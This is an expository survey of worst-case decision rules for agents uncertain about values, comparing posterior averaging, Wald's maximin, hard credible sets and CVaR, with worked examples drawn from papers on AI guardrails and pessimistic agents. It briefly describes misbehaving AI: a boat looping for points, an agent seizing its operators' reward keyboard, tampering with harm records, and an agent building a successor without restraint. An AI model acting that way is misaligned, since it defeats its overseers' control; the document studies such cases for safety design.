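# Hard sets and soft reweighting of value hypotheses in worst-case decision rules

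## Value hypotheses, posteriors and worst-case rules

A worst-case decision rule picks the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Statisticians and economists developed such rules in the mid-twentieth century for uncertainty about facts, and artificial intelligence researchers now also apply them to uncertainty about goals. For example, a household robot that has watched its owner tidy up for a week has some evidence of what the owner wants, but the evidence usually fits more than one account, and a plan that is excellent on one account may be disastrous on another.

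A value hypothesis is a complete candidate for what the agent should pursue, meaning that it assigns a number, the payoff, to every plan the agent could choose. A plan can be a single action, a decision, or a policy for acting over time. In machine learning, a value hypothesis is usually a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation and action, and a plan's payoff is the total reward expected from following it. An unsure agent spreads probability over several value hypotheses. The probabilities it assigns them after accounting for the evidence are its posterior.

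### Where the posterior comes from

One source of such a posterior is inverse reinforcement learning, the inference of a reward function from behaviour. The Bayesian version starts from a prior distribution over rewards and updates it on demonstrations by a person who acts well but not perfectly. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the standard model of such a person, in which better actions are exponentially more likely:

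P(a | s, H_i) = exp(k · Q_i(s, a)) / Σ_a′ exp(k · Q_i(s, a′))

Here Q_i(s, a) is the expected total reward under hypothesis H_i from taking action a in situation s and acting optimally afterwards, with later rewards counting somewhat less. The constant k measures how reliably the person picks the better action. Multiplying these probabilities over all the demonstrations gives the likelihood of H_i, which Bayes' rule combines with the prior.

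If two hypotheses start out equally likely, k is 1, and the person takes an action that is one point better than the only alternative under the first hypothesis and one point worse under the second, then the action has probability 0.73 under the first and 0.27 under the second. One such demonstration moves the odds to about 2.7 to 1 in favour of the first hypothesis, and three move them to about 20 to 1. If the margin were the same under both hypotheses, the odds would stay even after any number of demonstrations. Such ties are not rare. Bajgar and colleagues point out that several reward functions can explain the same behaviour equally well even with unlimited demonstrations, and having only a limited number adds further uncertainty.

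A designer can also write a reward down. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, not as the definition of it. In their example an engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target over dirt and grass, and writes a reward for those terrains without thinking of lava. They assume that a designer is likely to write a given reward to the extent that it leads to behaviour she would truly value in the setting she had in mind. Because Alice's setting had no lava, a reward that penalises lava and one that is neutral about it would have produced the same behaviour there, so the posterior rules out neither. On simulated grid maps with lava added, robots that planned cautiously over this posterior drove into the lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues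 acknowledge that the method cannot be expected to work unless the prior gives some weight to a reward close to the true one.

### Three plans, and the case for and against the average

In a made-up example for comparing the rules, an agent has three plans and three value hypotheses, with posterior probabilities 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02.

| Plan | H1 (0.90) | H2 (0.08) | H3 (0.02) | Posterior mean | Worst payoff |
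|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, bold | 10 | 8 | −60 | 8.44 | −60 |
| B, middle | 8 | 2 | 0 | 7.36 | 0 |
| C, cautious | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The posterior mean of a plan is its average payoff across the hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities. For plan A it is 0.90 × 10 + 0.08 × 8 + 0.02 × (−60) = 8.44, the highest of the three plans, so an agent that maximizes the posterior mean picks A.

A good argument for optimising for the mean of the reward posterior is that it minimises the agent's expected loss, as shown by Ramachandran and Amir, who introduced Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning in 2007. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) starts from this result to estimate rewards. But planning for the average payoff is equivalent to planning with one average reward function, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note, so the width of the posterior has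 no effect on the plan if the mean stays the same. In the table, the catastrophe under H3 takes only 1.2 points off plan A's score.

A defender of averaging would reply that a 2 per cent chance of −60 is worth exactly 1.2 points, so subtracting more counts the bad case twice. Ellsberg stated and answered this objection in 1961 in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*. The objection is sound for someone who trusts the probabilities, but someone who knows they rest on little evidence may sensibly want a plan whose expected payoff varies little across the range of reasonable probabilities, provided the plan does not give up too much expected payoff under the best-guess probabilities.

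This kind of distrust has a concrete basis when the uncertainty is about values. The 0.02 on H3 depends on the prior, on the assumed k and on which hypotheses the modeller included. If the right figure were 0.04, with H1 and H2 shrinking in proportion, plan B would beat plan A by 7.21 to 7.04. An error of two percentage points is well within what one should expect from such a model.

How much this matters depends on the stakes. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) contrasts a self-driving car that detects an unfamiliar object in the road with a robot vacuum cleaner that meets an unfamiliar pattern on the floor. The car should treat the object as a hazard, whereas a mistake by the vacuum cleaner would do little harm.

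### Wald's rule and the complaint against it

The classic alternative to the average is due to the statistician Abraham Wald. In terms of payoffs it is the maximin rule: choose the plan for which

min_i U_i(plan)

is highest, where U_i is the payoff under hypothesis i and the minimum runs over every hypothesis that the rule admits. Wald himself worked with losses, so his version minimises the largest loss and goes by the name of minimax. In Wald (1949), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, the existence of minimax solutions follows under rather weak conditions from theorems about two-person games in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

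The rule can usefully be pictured as a game in which the agent moves first. An imagined opponent, traditionally called Nature, sees the move and then places all the probability on whichever state of the world hurts the agent most (Watson and Holmes, 2015, *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*). According to *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli, 2011), a history of the period, Wald held that it was perhaps not unreasonable to behave as if Nature were hostile, though he did not suppose it really was, and he recommended the rule for problems where no prior distribution exists or nobody knows it.

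Over all three hypotheses in the example, maximin picks plan C because its worst payoff is 5, compared with 0 for B and −60 for A. Maximin does not use the posterior, so it would still pick C if H3 had a probability of one in a million, even though plan A would then have a posterior mean of about 9.84, nearly double that of C.

Watson and Holmes object that the worst-case rule is extremely pessimistic in every situation, whatever the evidence about which states are plausible. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, illustrates the problem with a New Yorker who can take a dull, badly paid job at home or an excellent one in Chicago, but must fly there to start it. The worst outcome of staying is a poor job and the worst outcome of going is death in a plane crash, so maximin forbids the flight, however safe flying is and however good the job. The same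 reasoning would forbid ever crossing a street. Harsanyi was attacking John Rawls's theory of justice, which relies on maximin, but his objection applies generally. He argued that it is irrational to let a bad outcome settle a decision however improbable it is. He granted that maximin sometimes gives sensible advice, but thought it does so only when it roughly agrees with choosing by the probability-weighted average.

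According to Giocoli, the statistician Leonard Savage objected that Wald's rule could in some cases make observation pointless, because no amount of experiment would lead the agent to act differently from someone in complete ignorance. An agent that learns values from demonstrations can have the same problem. Under the exponential model above, every action has some probability under every hypothesis with finite rewards, so no demonstration ever reduces a hypothesis's probability to zero. If the worst case is taken over every hypothesis with nonzero probability, the agent makes the same choice after a thousand demonstrations as it would have made before the first.

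Adding hypotheses makes things worse. Suppose someone proposes a hypothesis H4 that assigns −100 to plan C and 0 to the other two plans. Maximin now switches to plan B, even if H4 is extremely improbable. Someone could invent a ruinous hypothesis for every plan, and the agent's choice would then depend on those invented hypotheses.

### Two ways to limit the worst case

Wald meant his rule for people without usable probabilities. An agent with a posterior has them but may not trust them to be exact. It wants some protection against errors in them, without letting any conceivable hypothesis rule out an action on its own. Both main proposals keep the imagined opponent who chooses the worst case, but restrict what that opponent can do.

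A hard set, also known as a credible set, contains enough hypotheses to make up a chosen share of the posterior probability, such as 95 per cent. The opponent may pick any hypothesis in the set, however improbable, but none outside it.

Bounded reweighting keeps every hypothesis and lets the opponent raise the weight of any of them above its posterior probability, but only by a limited factor. The best-known rule of this type is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average payoff over the worst fraction of the posterior.

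The choice between them also depends on optimization pressure, which means how hard the agent can search for plans that score highly by its rule. An agent that picks from three plans exerts much less pressure than one that can generate and test millions, some of which will score highly only because of a flaw in the scoring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite a boat-racing game in which the boat looped in place to collect points instead of winning the race. Points can match winning in the cases a designer has in mind but stop matching it once a program finds a loophole.

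They built a version of the same failure into their grid maps. Two sensors agree about every terrain in training, but on the test map one reads lava as the target and the other reads it as grass. A robot that takes its written reward literally may head for the lava, while a robot that hedges between the sensors goes to a target on which both agree. A wide search for a high average can turn up plans like Plan A, which do slightly better under the probable hypotheses but lose a great deal under an improbable one.

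### Scale and notation

Unlike averages, worst-case rules need a common zero point across hypotheses. Adding 70 to every plan's payoff under H3 changes that column to 10, 70 and 75. The differences between plans under H3 stay the same, and every posterior mean rises by the same 1.4 points. Yet maximin now picks plan A, whose worst payoff is 8, over C with 5 and B with 2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues met this problem in practice and concluded that rewards need a reference point. Of the several they tried, the average behaviour from the training setting worked best, although they expected the right choice to vary with the situation. In the three-plan example, the payoffs are already on one scale, with zero as the same baseline under every hypothesis.

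The symbols are as follows.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| H_i | Value hypothesis i |
| p_i | Posterior probability of H_i |
| U_i | Payoff of a plan under H_i |
| q_i | Weight that the imagined opponent gives to H_i |
| β | Coverage: the share of posterior probability that a hard set must contain |
| α | Tail level: the fraction of the posterior that CVaR averages over |

CVaR equals the posterior mean when α = 1 and approaches the full worst case as α approaches 0. The density bound q_i ≤ p_i/α limits the opponent, and a smaller α loosens this bound, which makes the agent more cautious.

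The meaning of α varies between papers. For Brown and colleagues, α is one minus the α used here. They use values between 0.9 and 1 for cautious agents, so their 0.95 is 0.05 here. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, α is the demonstrator's "rationality factor", the constant written k above, and is unrelated to caution. *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also uses α for this constant but calls it inverse temperature. Bajgar and colleagues write the constant as β, but their β is unrelated to the coverage β of a hard set.

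## The case for a hard set of plausible hypotheses

People who favour a hard set separate two steps that averaging combines. They first use the posterior to decide which hypotheses remain plausible. Then they compare plans without letting a gain under one plausible hypothesis offset a disaster under another.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, explain the idea with a committee of wise people. Each member has a theory of the world, all the theories fit the data equally well, and one of them is correct, but nobody knows which. Suppose nine of ten members put the probability that an action would do harm at 1 per cent and the tenth puts it at 80 per cent. The average is 8.9 per cent, which is far too low if the tenth member is right. The highest estimate cannot be too low, because it is at least as high as the correct member's. Real theories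 are not equally credible, so the committee's members have to be selected by the posterior probability of their theories.

Bengio and colleagues wanted a guardrail that checks each of an AI system's actions in advance and blocks any whose risk of harm is too high. Such a check needs an upper bound on the true risk, which an average does not provide.

Restricting the worst case to plausible hypotheses also addresses some complaints about Wald's rule. Harsanyi's New Yorker may fly to Chicago if a crash is too improbable to count as plausible, and a critic can no longer change the agent's choice by inventing a disastrous hypothesis with a probability of one in a million.

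### Two ways to draw the line

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an idealised agent whose hypotheses are models of the world. Each model predicts the observations and rewards that follow from the agent's actions. At every step the agent does the following:

1. It updates its posterior over the models by Bayes' rule.
2. It ranks the models from most to least probable.
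3. It admits models from the top of the ranking until their combined probability exceeds β.
4. It follows the policy whose lowest expected reward over the admitted models is highest.

Cohen and Hutter call an agent with β = 0.95 "95% pessimistic".

Bengio and colleagues use the same ranking but a different stopping rule. They admit the nth hypothesis if it holds at least a set fraction of the combined probability of itself and everything above it:

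p_n ≥ θ · (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_n)

They write this fraction as α, but here it is θ because α already stands for the tail level of CVaR. Once one hypothesis fails the test, every lower-ranked hypothesis fails too, because p_n never increases as we move down the ranking, while the sum grows. Both rules therefore admit hypotheses in order from the top of the ranking and differ only in where they stop.

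The coverage rule and the fraction rule can admit sets of very different sizes. With a thousand equally probable hypotheses, 95 per cent coverage admits 951 of them, while the fraction rule with θ = 0.02 admits only 50. Either set therefore depends on how finely the modeller divided the possibilities. The fraction rule also limits the size of the set, however many hypotheses there are in total. If the most probable hypothesis has a posterior of one half, θ = 0.02 admits at most 35.

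In the running example the posteriors are 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and the rules give these sets:

| Admitted | Coverage β | Fraction θ | Worst of A | Worst of B | Worst of C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | below 0.90 | above 0.082 | 10 | 8 | 5 | A |
| H1, H2 | 0.90 to just under 0.98 | above 0.02, up to 0.082 | 8 | 2 | 5 | A |
| H1, H2, H3 | 0.98 or more | 0.02 or less | −60 | 0 | 5 | C |

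So an agent that uses a hard set picks the bold plan A at 95 per cent coverage and the cautious plan C at 99 per cent. In this example it does not pick the compromise plan B at any coverage level, because C beats B by 5 to 0 if the set contains H3, and A beats B under both of the other hypotheses if it does not.

A hard set is more cautious than an average only about the hypotheses it includes. The 95 per cent agent excludes H3, so it ignores the possible loss of 60 and is less cautious about H3 than an agent that averages.

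A hard set lets the agent learn, which answers Savage's worry about the unrestricted worst case. The 99 per cent agent starts with all three hypotheses and picks C. One demonstration like those in the previous section, but favouring H1 and H2 over H3, lowers the probability of H3 from 2 per cent to about 0.7 per cent. H1 and H2 now cover more than 99 per cent, so H3 drops out and the agent switches to A. For world models, Cohen and Hutter prove that as data accumulate, every model in the set comes to agree with the true one about what the agent will observe under its own policy.

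### From facts to values

Both papers are about models of the world, but their constructions need only a prior over hypotheses, the probability of the data under each hypothesis, and a number for each plan under each hypothesis. An agent with value hypotheses has all three. The exponential model of the demonstrator gives the probability of the data, and the payoff U_i replaces the expected reward.

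The papers include cases where two hypotheses agree about the facts but differ about what has value. Cohen and Hutter imagine an operator in Oxford who types in the agent's reward at a keyboard. In one model the reward is whatever number someone types, and in another it is how satisfied the operators are. Both models fit the record as long as the operator types honestly. Under the first, the best plan may be to seize the keyboard, and an ordinary Bayesian agent would benefit from trying this to find out which model is right. An agent that takes the worst case over both models assigns the seizure no more than its value under the second model, which is presumably very low. Cohen and Hutter offer this only as informal motivation.

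Bengio and colleagues describe a similar pair of theories. In one, the variable for harm means that harm has occurred, and in the other it means that someone has recorded harm. The two theories agree until the recording fails, so no earlier data can favour the first. If the first theory also treats tampering with the record as harmful, keeping it in the set gives a guardrail grounds to block the first attempt at tampering.

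The guarantees below require the truth to be among the hypotheses, and this condition is more demanding when the hypotheses are about values. An agent that learns from demonstrations needs a hypothesis that is correct about both what the person wants and how the person acts on it. If people do not choose the way the exponential model assumes, the correct reward function is paired with the wrong probabilities for the data, and further demonstrations can lead the agent to exclude it from the set.

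### Why the truth stays in the set

A run of misleading evidence can lower the posterior of the true hypothesis, but the drop is unlikely to exceed a certain limit. The argument for hard sets depends on this limit.

Let W be one divided by the posterior probability of the truth. When the agent sees an observation z, Bayes' rule multiplies W by M(z)/P*(z), where P*(z) is the probability of z under the true hypothesis and M(z) is its average probability over the whole posterior. The observation really does occur with probability P*(z), so the expected multiplier is

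Σ_z P*(z) · M(z)/P*(z) = Σ_z M(z) ≤ 1

where the sum runs over the observations that are possible under the truth. On average, then, W does not rise. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a supermartingale.

For instance, suppose two hypotheses start with equal probability, so that W is 2. The owner has a 50 per cent chance of taking some action under the true hypothesis and an 80 per cent chance under its rival. If the owner takes the action, the posterior probability of the true hypothesis falls to 0.385 and W rises to 2.6. If not, the posterior rises to 0.714 and W falls to 1.4. Each outcome has probability one half, so the expected value of W is still 2.

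A theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939 covers the whole future at once: the probability that such a quantity ever reaches λ times its starting value is at most 1/λ. Bengio and colleagues compare W to the price of a share. If the price multiplied by λ more often than that, an investor could expect to profit by buying at the start and selling whenever it did, and nobody can expect to profit from a share whose price does not rise on average. Setting λ = 1/δ gives the result that matters here:

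With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the truth never falls below δ times its prior.

If the truth has a prior of 0.1 and δ is 0.05, its posterior stays at or above 0.005 for all time with probability at least 95 per cent. Any θ below 0.005 then keeps the truth in the set for all time with the same probability. As long as the truth is in the set, the highest harm probability in the set is at least the true one for every action the agent considers. Likewise, for value hypotheses, a plan's true payoff is no lower than its worst payoff over the set.

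The observations need not be independent, and the hypotheses need not be distinguishable, which matters because different reward functions often explain the same behaviour. Bengio and colleagues also give a simpler result for independent data, in which the true theory eventually becomes the most probable, but it requires each theory to make different predictions from the others.

Coverage sets give the same protection, but β must be higher than the desired probability of keeping the truth in the set. A coverage set leaves out less than 1 − β of the posterior, so it includes the truth whenever the truth's posterior is at least 1 − β. With a prior of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this requires β to be about 0.995. At β = 0.95, the argument shows only that the truth stays in for all time with probability of about one half. The guarantee is harder to meet than 95 per cent coverage because it applies to one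 particular truth at all moments, while coverage is an average over the hypotheses that might be true at one moment.

No better limit holds in general. Suppose the true hypothesis gives a particular first observation probability δ, a rival gives it probability 1, and the two agree about everything afterwards. With probability δ, this misleading observation occurs and the posterior of the true hypothesis drops to roughly δ times its prior (if the prior was small). Later evidence can't raise it again, because both hypotheses predict that evidence equally well.

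A practical weakness is that choosing θ requires a lower bound on the prior probability of the true hypothesis, and the designer does not know which hypothesis is true. The bound is 0.1 for ten equally likely hypotheses, but an infinite list must include hypotheses with arbitrarily small priors, so no fixed θ gives a guarantee for every hypothesis.

Bengio and colleagues considered a version without a cut-off. It multiplies each theory's posterior by its harm probability, takes the largest product and divides it by δ times the true theory's prior. The result is also an upper bound on the true risk, but often a useless one. With the same prior and δ as above, the divisor is 0.005, so a theory with a posterior of one half and a harm probability of 1 per cent produces a bound of 100 per cent. They prefer the hard set because its bound is much tighter, though they note that approximating the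 set is much more difficult than approximating the posterior alone.

### Respecting precedent

Cohen and Hutter use the same limit for a different purpose. They want an agent to avoid catastrophes that its designers cannot define in advance, so they make it less likely to do anything for the first time.

A reluctant agent explores little, so it has a mentor, which may be a person or a policy known to be safe. At each step the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its posteriors and calculates how well the mentor would do in that world. The agent lets the mentor choose the action if the mentor's value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if the agent's worst-case value is zero. In the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers to the mentor goes to zero.

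The safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened, such as a particular kind of accident. Consider a spoiled copy of the true world model, identical to it until E happens and with zero reward for ever afterwards. While E has not happened, no evidence can tell the copy from the original, so the ratio between their probabilities stays fixed. Since the posterior of the truth rarely falls far, the posterior of the copy rarely does either, and a large enough β keeps the copy in the set. Any policy that brings about E then has a worst-case value of zero. The agent either finds a policy with a positive worst case or defers to the mentor. In symbols, with w_E for the prior probability of the spoiled copy,

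P(the agent is never the first to cause E) ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/w_E

The theorem has four main assumptions:

- The true environment is one of the models.
- The spoiled copy is one of them too. Cohen and Hutter secure this by including every model that a program can run within some budget of time and memory, and by restricting E to events that a program can detect within a related budget.
- Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the rewards that the agent really receives never fall below some small positive number.
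- The mentor would not cause the catastrophe. The theorem only stops the agent from going first.

No one has to write down what E is. If E is "an action the mentor would never take", and a program can check this within the budget, the probability that the agent ever takes such an action goes to zero as β approaches 1.

The formula also shows how much pessimism this needs. If the spoiled copy has a prior of one in a thousand, a 95 per cent guarantee requires β = 0.99995. At β = 0.95 the right-hand side is negative, so the theorem gives no guarantee. Cohen and Hutter reply that the mentor could act alone for a while before the agent starts, which would raise the probabilities of both the true model and its copy. If the true model reaches 0.9 this way and the copy has one hundredth of its weight, the required β falls only to 0.99955.

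Such an agent need not be cautious about everything. In an example from the paper, a mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between one action that gives a reward of 1 and another that gives one half. For any β, the pessimistic agent eventually chooses the better action more than half the time. But the theorem covers good events as well as bad ones, so an agent cautious enough to avoid every unprecedented accident would also leave some unprecedented successes to its mentor. Cohen and Hutter also say that the agent is computationally tractable only when its class of models is very simple.

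### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested guardrails on a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several arms and receives a random reward. Each of the ten arms had its own combination of ten features, which were either present or absent. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determined which features counted toward the reward. The reward was the number of those features the chosen arm had, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The agent began with equal probabilities for all 1,024 possible lists and updated them after each reward. It tended to choose arms with higher expected rewards.

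If a reward exceeded the best arm's average reward, the bandit exploded and the agent died. Otherwise the episode ended after 25 steps, or earlier if the guardrail rejected every arm.

Each of the four guardrails estimated the probability of an explosion and forbade an arm if the estimate exceeded a chosen limit. The guardrails can disagree sharply, for example when three theories have posteriors of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 and assign an action risks of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.90, respectively.

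| Guardrail | Estimated risk | Verdict at a limit of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the posterior | 0.031 | allow |
| Theory with the largest product of posterior and risk | 0.90 | reject |
| Highest risk in the set, θ = 0.05 | 0.05 | allow |
| Highest risk in the set, θ = 0.01 | 0.90 | reject |
| Risk under the true theory ("cheating") | 0.01, 0.05 or 0.90 | depends on the truth |

Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes and recorded average rewards and deaths at several limits. The cheating guardrail, which no real system could use, allowed no deaths at low enough limits but a moderately high death rate at a limit of 0.1. The guardrail based on the posterior average also allowed no deaths at low limits and some at higher ones.

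A limit on the risk of each action has to be far stricter than the risk one would accept over a lifetime, because the risk accumulates. In this game, a limit of 0.1 is too loose. The best arm explodes with probability 0.5, an arm that pays one point less on average with probability 0.16, and one that pays two points less with probability 0.023. At a limit of 0.1, the cheating guardrail forbids the first two kinds but allows the third, and 25 pulls of such an arm kill the agent 44 per cent of the time. A limit of 0.01 forbids the third kind as well and lowers the risk over a full episode to about 3 per cent, but the agent must then settle for arms that pay at least three points less than the best on average.

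As long as the true list is in the set, the hard-set guardrail rejects everything that the cheating guardrail rejects, and usually more. The extra rejections reduce the reward, and the episode ends early if no arm is left. Since every list has a prior of 1/1,024, a 95 per cent guarantee requires θ to be below about 0.00005.

The experiment is weak evidence for taking the worst case over a set, because plain averaging also prevented all deaths at low limits. But the conditions favoured averaging, because the experimenters drew the hidden list from exactly the distribution that the agent used as its prior. This made the agent's probabilities trustworthy, and the case for a hard set depends on situations where those probabilities can't be trusted.

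### Does a minimum waste knowledge?

In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, AI alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong argues against maximising a minimum. He considers an agent that knows every variable that might matter but is unsure what role each plays. Some may be ordinary goods that add up, some may be necessities without which those goods are worthless, and some may be disastrous if they fall below zero. Each assignment of roles gives one utility function. Armstrong compares an agent that maximises the average of these functions with one that maximises their minimum.

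Suppose exactly one of ten things is necessary, but we don't know which. A plan would ruin one of the ten but raise the total of ordinary goods from 100 to 120. There is a one in ten chance that the ruined thing was the necessary one, so the plan's average score is 0.9 × 120 = 108, and it is worth doing. Its minimum score is zero. Armstrong's version has a trillion trillion candidates, and an agent that uses the minimum still treats every one as essential. The problem is worse if one candidate is already below zero, because the minimum is then zero whatever else happens. The agent would give up nearly all the ordinary goods for a tiny chance of repairing that one thing.

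Filtering by probability does not remove the difficulty. The ten hypotheses in the example are equally likely, so 95 per cent coverage requires including all of them, and the veto remains. A defender can reply that the figure of 0.9 is only as reliable as the assumption of equal probabilities, but someone who knows that exactly one in ten matters has useful information that the minimum does not use.

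Armstrong then argues more broadly that anyone who prefers a minimum must have some reason to think that the average would go wrong. Once they state that problem, they can estimate how bad it is and how much would be worth giving up to avoid it. If the average includes these estimates, it will do at least as well as the minimum. He describes this argument as "not fully proven".

A reader's comment on *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* gives a counterexample. A vehicle has to cross ground where an opponent has buried a limited number of landmines, some of them duds. If the driver can predict where the mines are, or even assign probabilities to their positions, she can minimise the expected risk. If she knows only that the opponent is trying to hit her, she has to work out the worst distribution of mines, because the opponent will have chosen it.

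Suppose a driver gets 10 for arriving by a short road and 8 for arriving by a long one, and her opponent has one mine that works half the time. If she thinks the mine is equally likely to be on either road, her expected payoff is 7.5 on the short road and 6 on the long one, so she always takes the short road. An opponent who foresees this will mine the short road, which lowers her expected payoff to 5. If she instead takes the short road with probability 4/9, her expected payoff is about 6.7 wherever the mine is.

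The reply shows that a worst-case calculation is necessary when something chooses the true hypothesis in response to how the agent decides. It does not fully refute Armstrong, because once the driver has solved the game, she can describe the result as an average in which the short road has the mine with probability 2/3, although she had to solve for the worst case to find that probability. The reply also does not show that uncertainty about values is like a minefield. An owner's wishes do not change to thwart the robot, so the analogy holds only if something else opposes it. The main candidate is the robot's own search for high-scoring plans.

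*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) gives Armstrong's broader claim some support. It obtains a precedent guarantee by averaging over models instead of taking a minimum. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows for a very large loss, −L. After long experience of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying something new and a lot to lose. If its expected value falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over.

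Suppose L is 999 and the agent assigns a probability of 0.002 to a permanent loss. Its expected value is then at most 1 − 1,000 × 0.002 = −1, and the mentor steps in. In general, a probability of 2/(L + 1) is enough for the mentor to step in, so L serves much the same purpose as a plausibility threshold. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is large enough, the agent never causes an event before a mentor does. The required L doubles with each extra bit in the shortest program that can recognise the event.

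This agent is simpler than Cohen and Hutter's, has a tighter safety bound, and comes with a rate at which its performance approaches that of its best mentor. So at least one reason for using a minimum also applies to an average, as Armstrong predicted, though the average also needed a deliberately extreme loss and a separate rule for handing over control. Like the earlier agent, this one is not computable and cannot tell good novelty from bad. Ebtekar and Cohen add that it might build a successor without the same restraint, which the mentor might be unable to stop.

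### Guardrails in 2025 and 2026

The idea of giving each plausible reading of a goal a veto reappeared in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). The paper proposes Scientist AI, which would predict events without pursuing goals of its own and could serve as a guardrail for other AI systems. Scientist AI would raise a warning if the probability of harm crossed a threshold, or if harm was plausible under any reasonable interpretation of the safety goals. The second condition effectively treats those interpretations as a hard set of value hypotheses.

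*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer design, a version of Scientist AI that relies on a single posterior. Its guardrail compares the predicted odds of harm if the system acts with the odds if it abstains, on a logarithmic scale, and blocks the action if the increase is too large. A rise in risk from 1 to 3 per cent counts for about as much as a rise from 0.01 to 0.03 per cent, so the check can detect small risks. But it does not search for the plausible theory that predicts the most harm. The safety argument covers hidden goals in the predictor itself, and it measures harm by what the posterior implies rather than by what is actually true. If the posterior gives too little weight to the one theory that predicts the harm, the committee problem returns. LawZero, the research organisation developing Scientist AI, nevertheless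 presents it as a way to monitor and restrain the most advanced systems.

Two obstacles may explain the move away from an explicit set. The first is excessive caution. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio lists as an open question how to avoid underestimating harm without massively overestimating it. The second is computation, because a hard-set guardrail must approximate the posterior well and then, before every action, search the set for the most alarming theory. Bengio is more hopeful about computation, since more computing power can improve estimates of the posterior even without new data. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) drops the posterior, which it treats as intractable without strong assumptions. Its agent instead gets its guarantee by asking a mentor for help.

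## The case for bounded reweighting with conditional value-at-risk

In the three-plan example, a hard set with 95 per cent coverage ignores H3, and one with 99 per cent coverage makes H3 decisive. Supporters of bounded reweighting think neither treatment suits a hypothesis with a probability of 2 per cent. They would allow H3 more weight than its probability, but only up to a fixed multiple of it. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which financial mathematicians developed to measure the risk of large losses, applies such a limit.

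### Averaging over the worst part of the posterior

To find the CVaR of a plan at level α, rank the hypotheses from the lowest payoff to the highest, take them in that order until their combined posterior probability reaches α, and average the payoffs over that portion. Often only part of the last hypothesis fits, and then only that part counts. For plan A at α = 0.05, the worst 5 per cent consists of all of H3 and three of the eight percentage points of H2:

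(0.02 × (−60) + 0.03 × 8) / 0.05 = −19.2

The same calculation gives 1.2 for plan B and 5 for plan C, so the agent picks C.

An older measure, value-at-risk (VaR), is the payoff at the edge of this portion, which is 8 for plan A. It would still be 8 if the loss under H3 were 60 million. In *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002) regard this as a very serious shortcoming, because VaR cannot distinguish a tail slightly worse than the threshold from a ruinous one. An agent that maximized VaR at α = 0.05 would pick plan A.

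Simpler definitions that do not split H2 give the wrong value. Averaging over every hypothesis that assigns a value at or below the VaR covers 10 per cent of the posterior and gives −5.6, while averaging only over those that assign a value below the VaR covers 2 per cent and gives −60. The first average also jumps from −60 at α = 0.02 to −5.6 at any α slightly above it, whereas the true CVaR rises gradually and is still about −56.8 at α = 0.021. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, warn that when the distribution has jumps, careless definitions can also lose coherence, a set of consistency properties explained below.

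Posteriors over value hypotheses usually do have jumps, because they consist of a short list of hypotheses or a finite sample. For this reason Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, use a formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev proved for every kind of distribution. In terms of payoffs it is

CVaR_α = max over t of [ t − (1/α) · Σ_i p_i · max(t − U_i, 0) ]

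Here t is a candidate for the threshold, and the sum is the average amount by which the payoff falls short of t. With a finite list of hypotheses, trying each payoff as t is enough. For plan A, t = −60 gives −60, t = 8 gives −19.2 and t = 10 gives −21.2. The largest result, −19.2, is the CVaR, and the t that produces it, 8, is the VaR.

### An opponent with limited weights

CVaR is also the result of a game like the one that illustrates Wald's rule. The opponent chooses weights q_i to make the plan's average payoff as low as possible, but may not raise any weight above 1/α times the posterior probability:

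CVaR_α = min over q of Σ_i q_i · U_i, where 0 ≤ q_i ≤ p_i/α and Σ_i q_i = 1

The opponent's best move is simple:

1. Rank the hypotheses from the lowest payoff to the highest.
2. Give each one in turn its maximum weight, p_i/α, as long as the total stays at or below 1.
3. Give whatever weight is left to the next hypothesis, and none to the rest.

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, compare this to packing a knapsack with goods that can be cut to size, where it is best to pack the most valuable goods first. At α = 0.05 the caps are 18 for H1, 1.6 for H2 and 0.4 for H3. No weight can exceed 1, so only the cap on H3 matters. Against plan A, the opponent puts 0.4 on H3 and the remaining 0.6 on H2, so the average payoff is 0.4 × (−60) + 0.6 × 8 = −19.2.

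Bounded reweighting matches the tail average because each hypothesis wholly within the worst 5 per cent makes up a share p_i/0.05 of that tail, which is its cap. The hypothesis at the edge makes up the rest.

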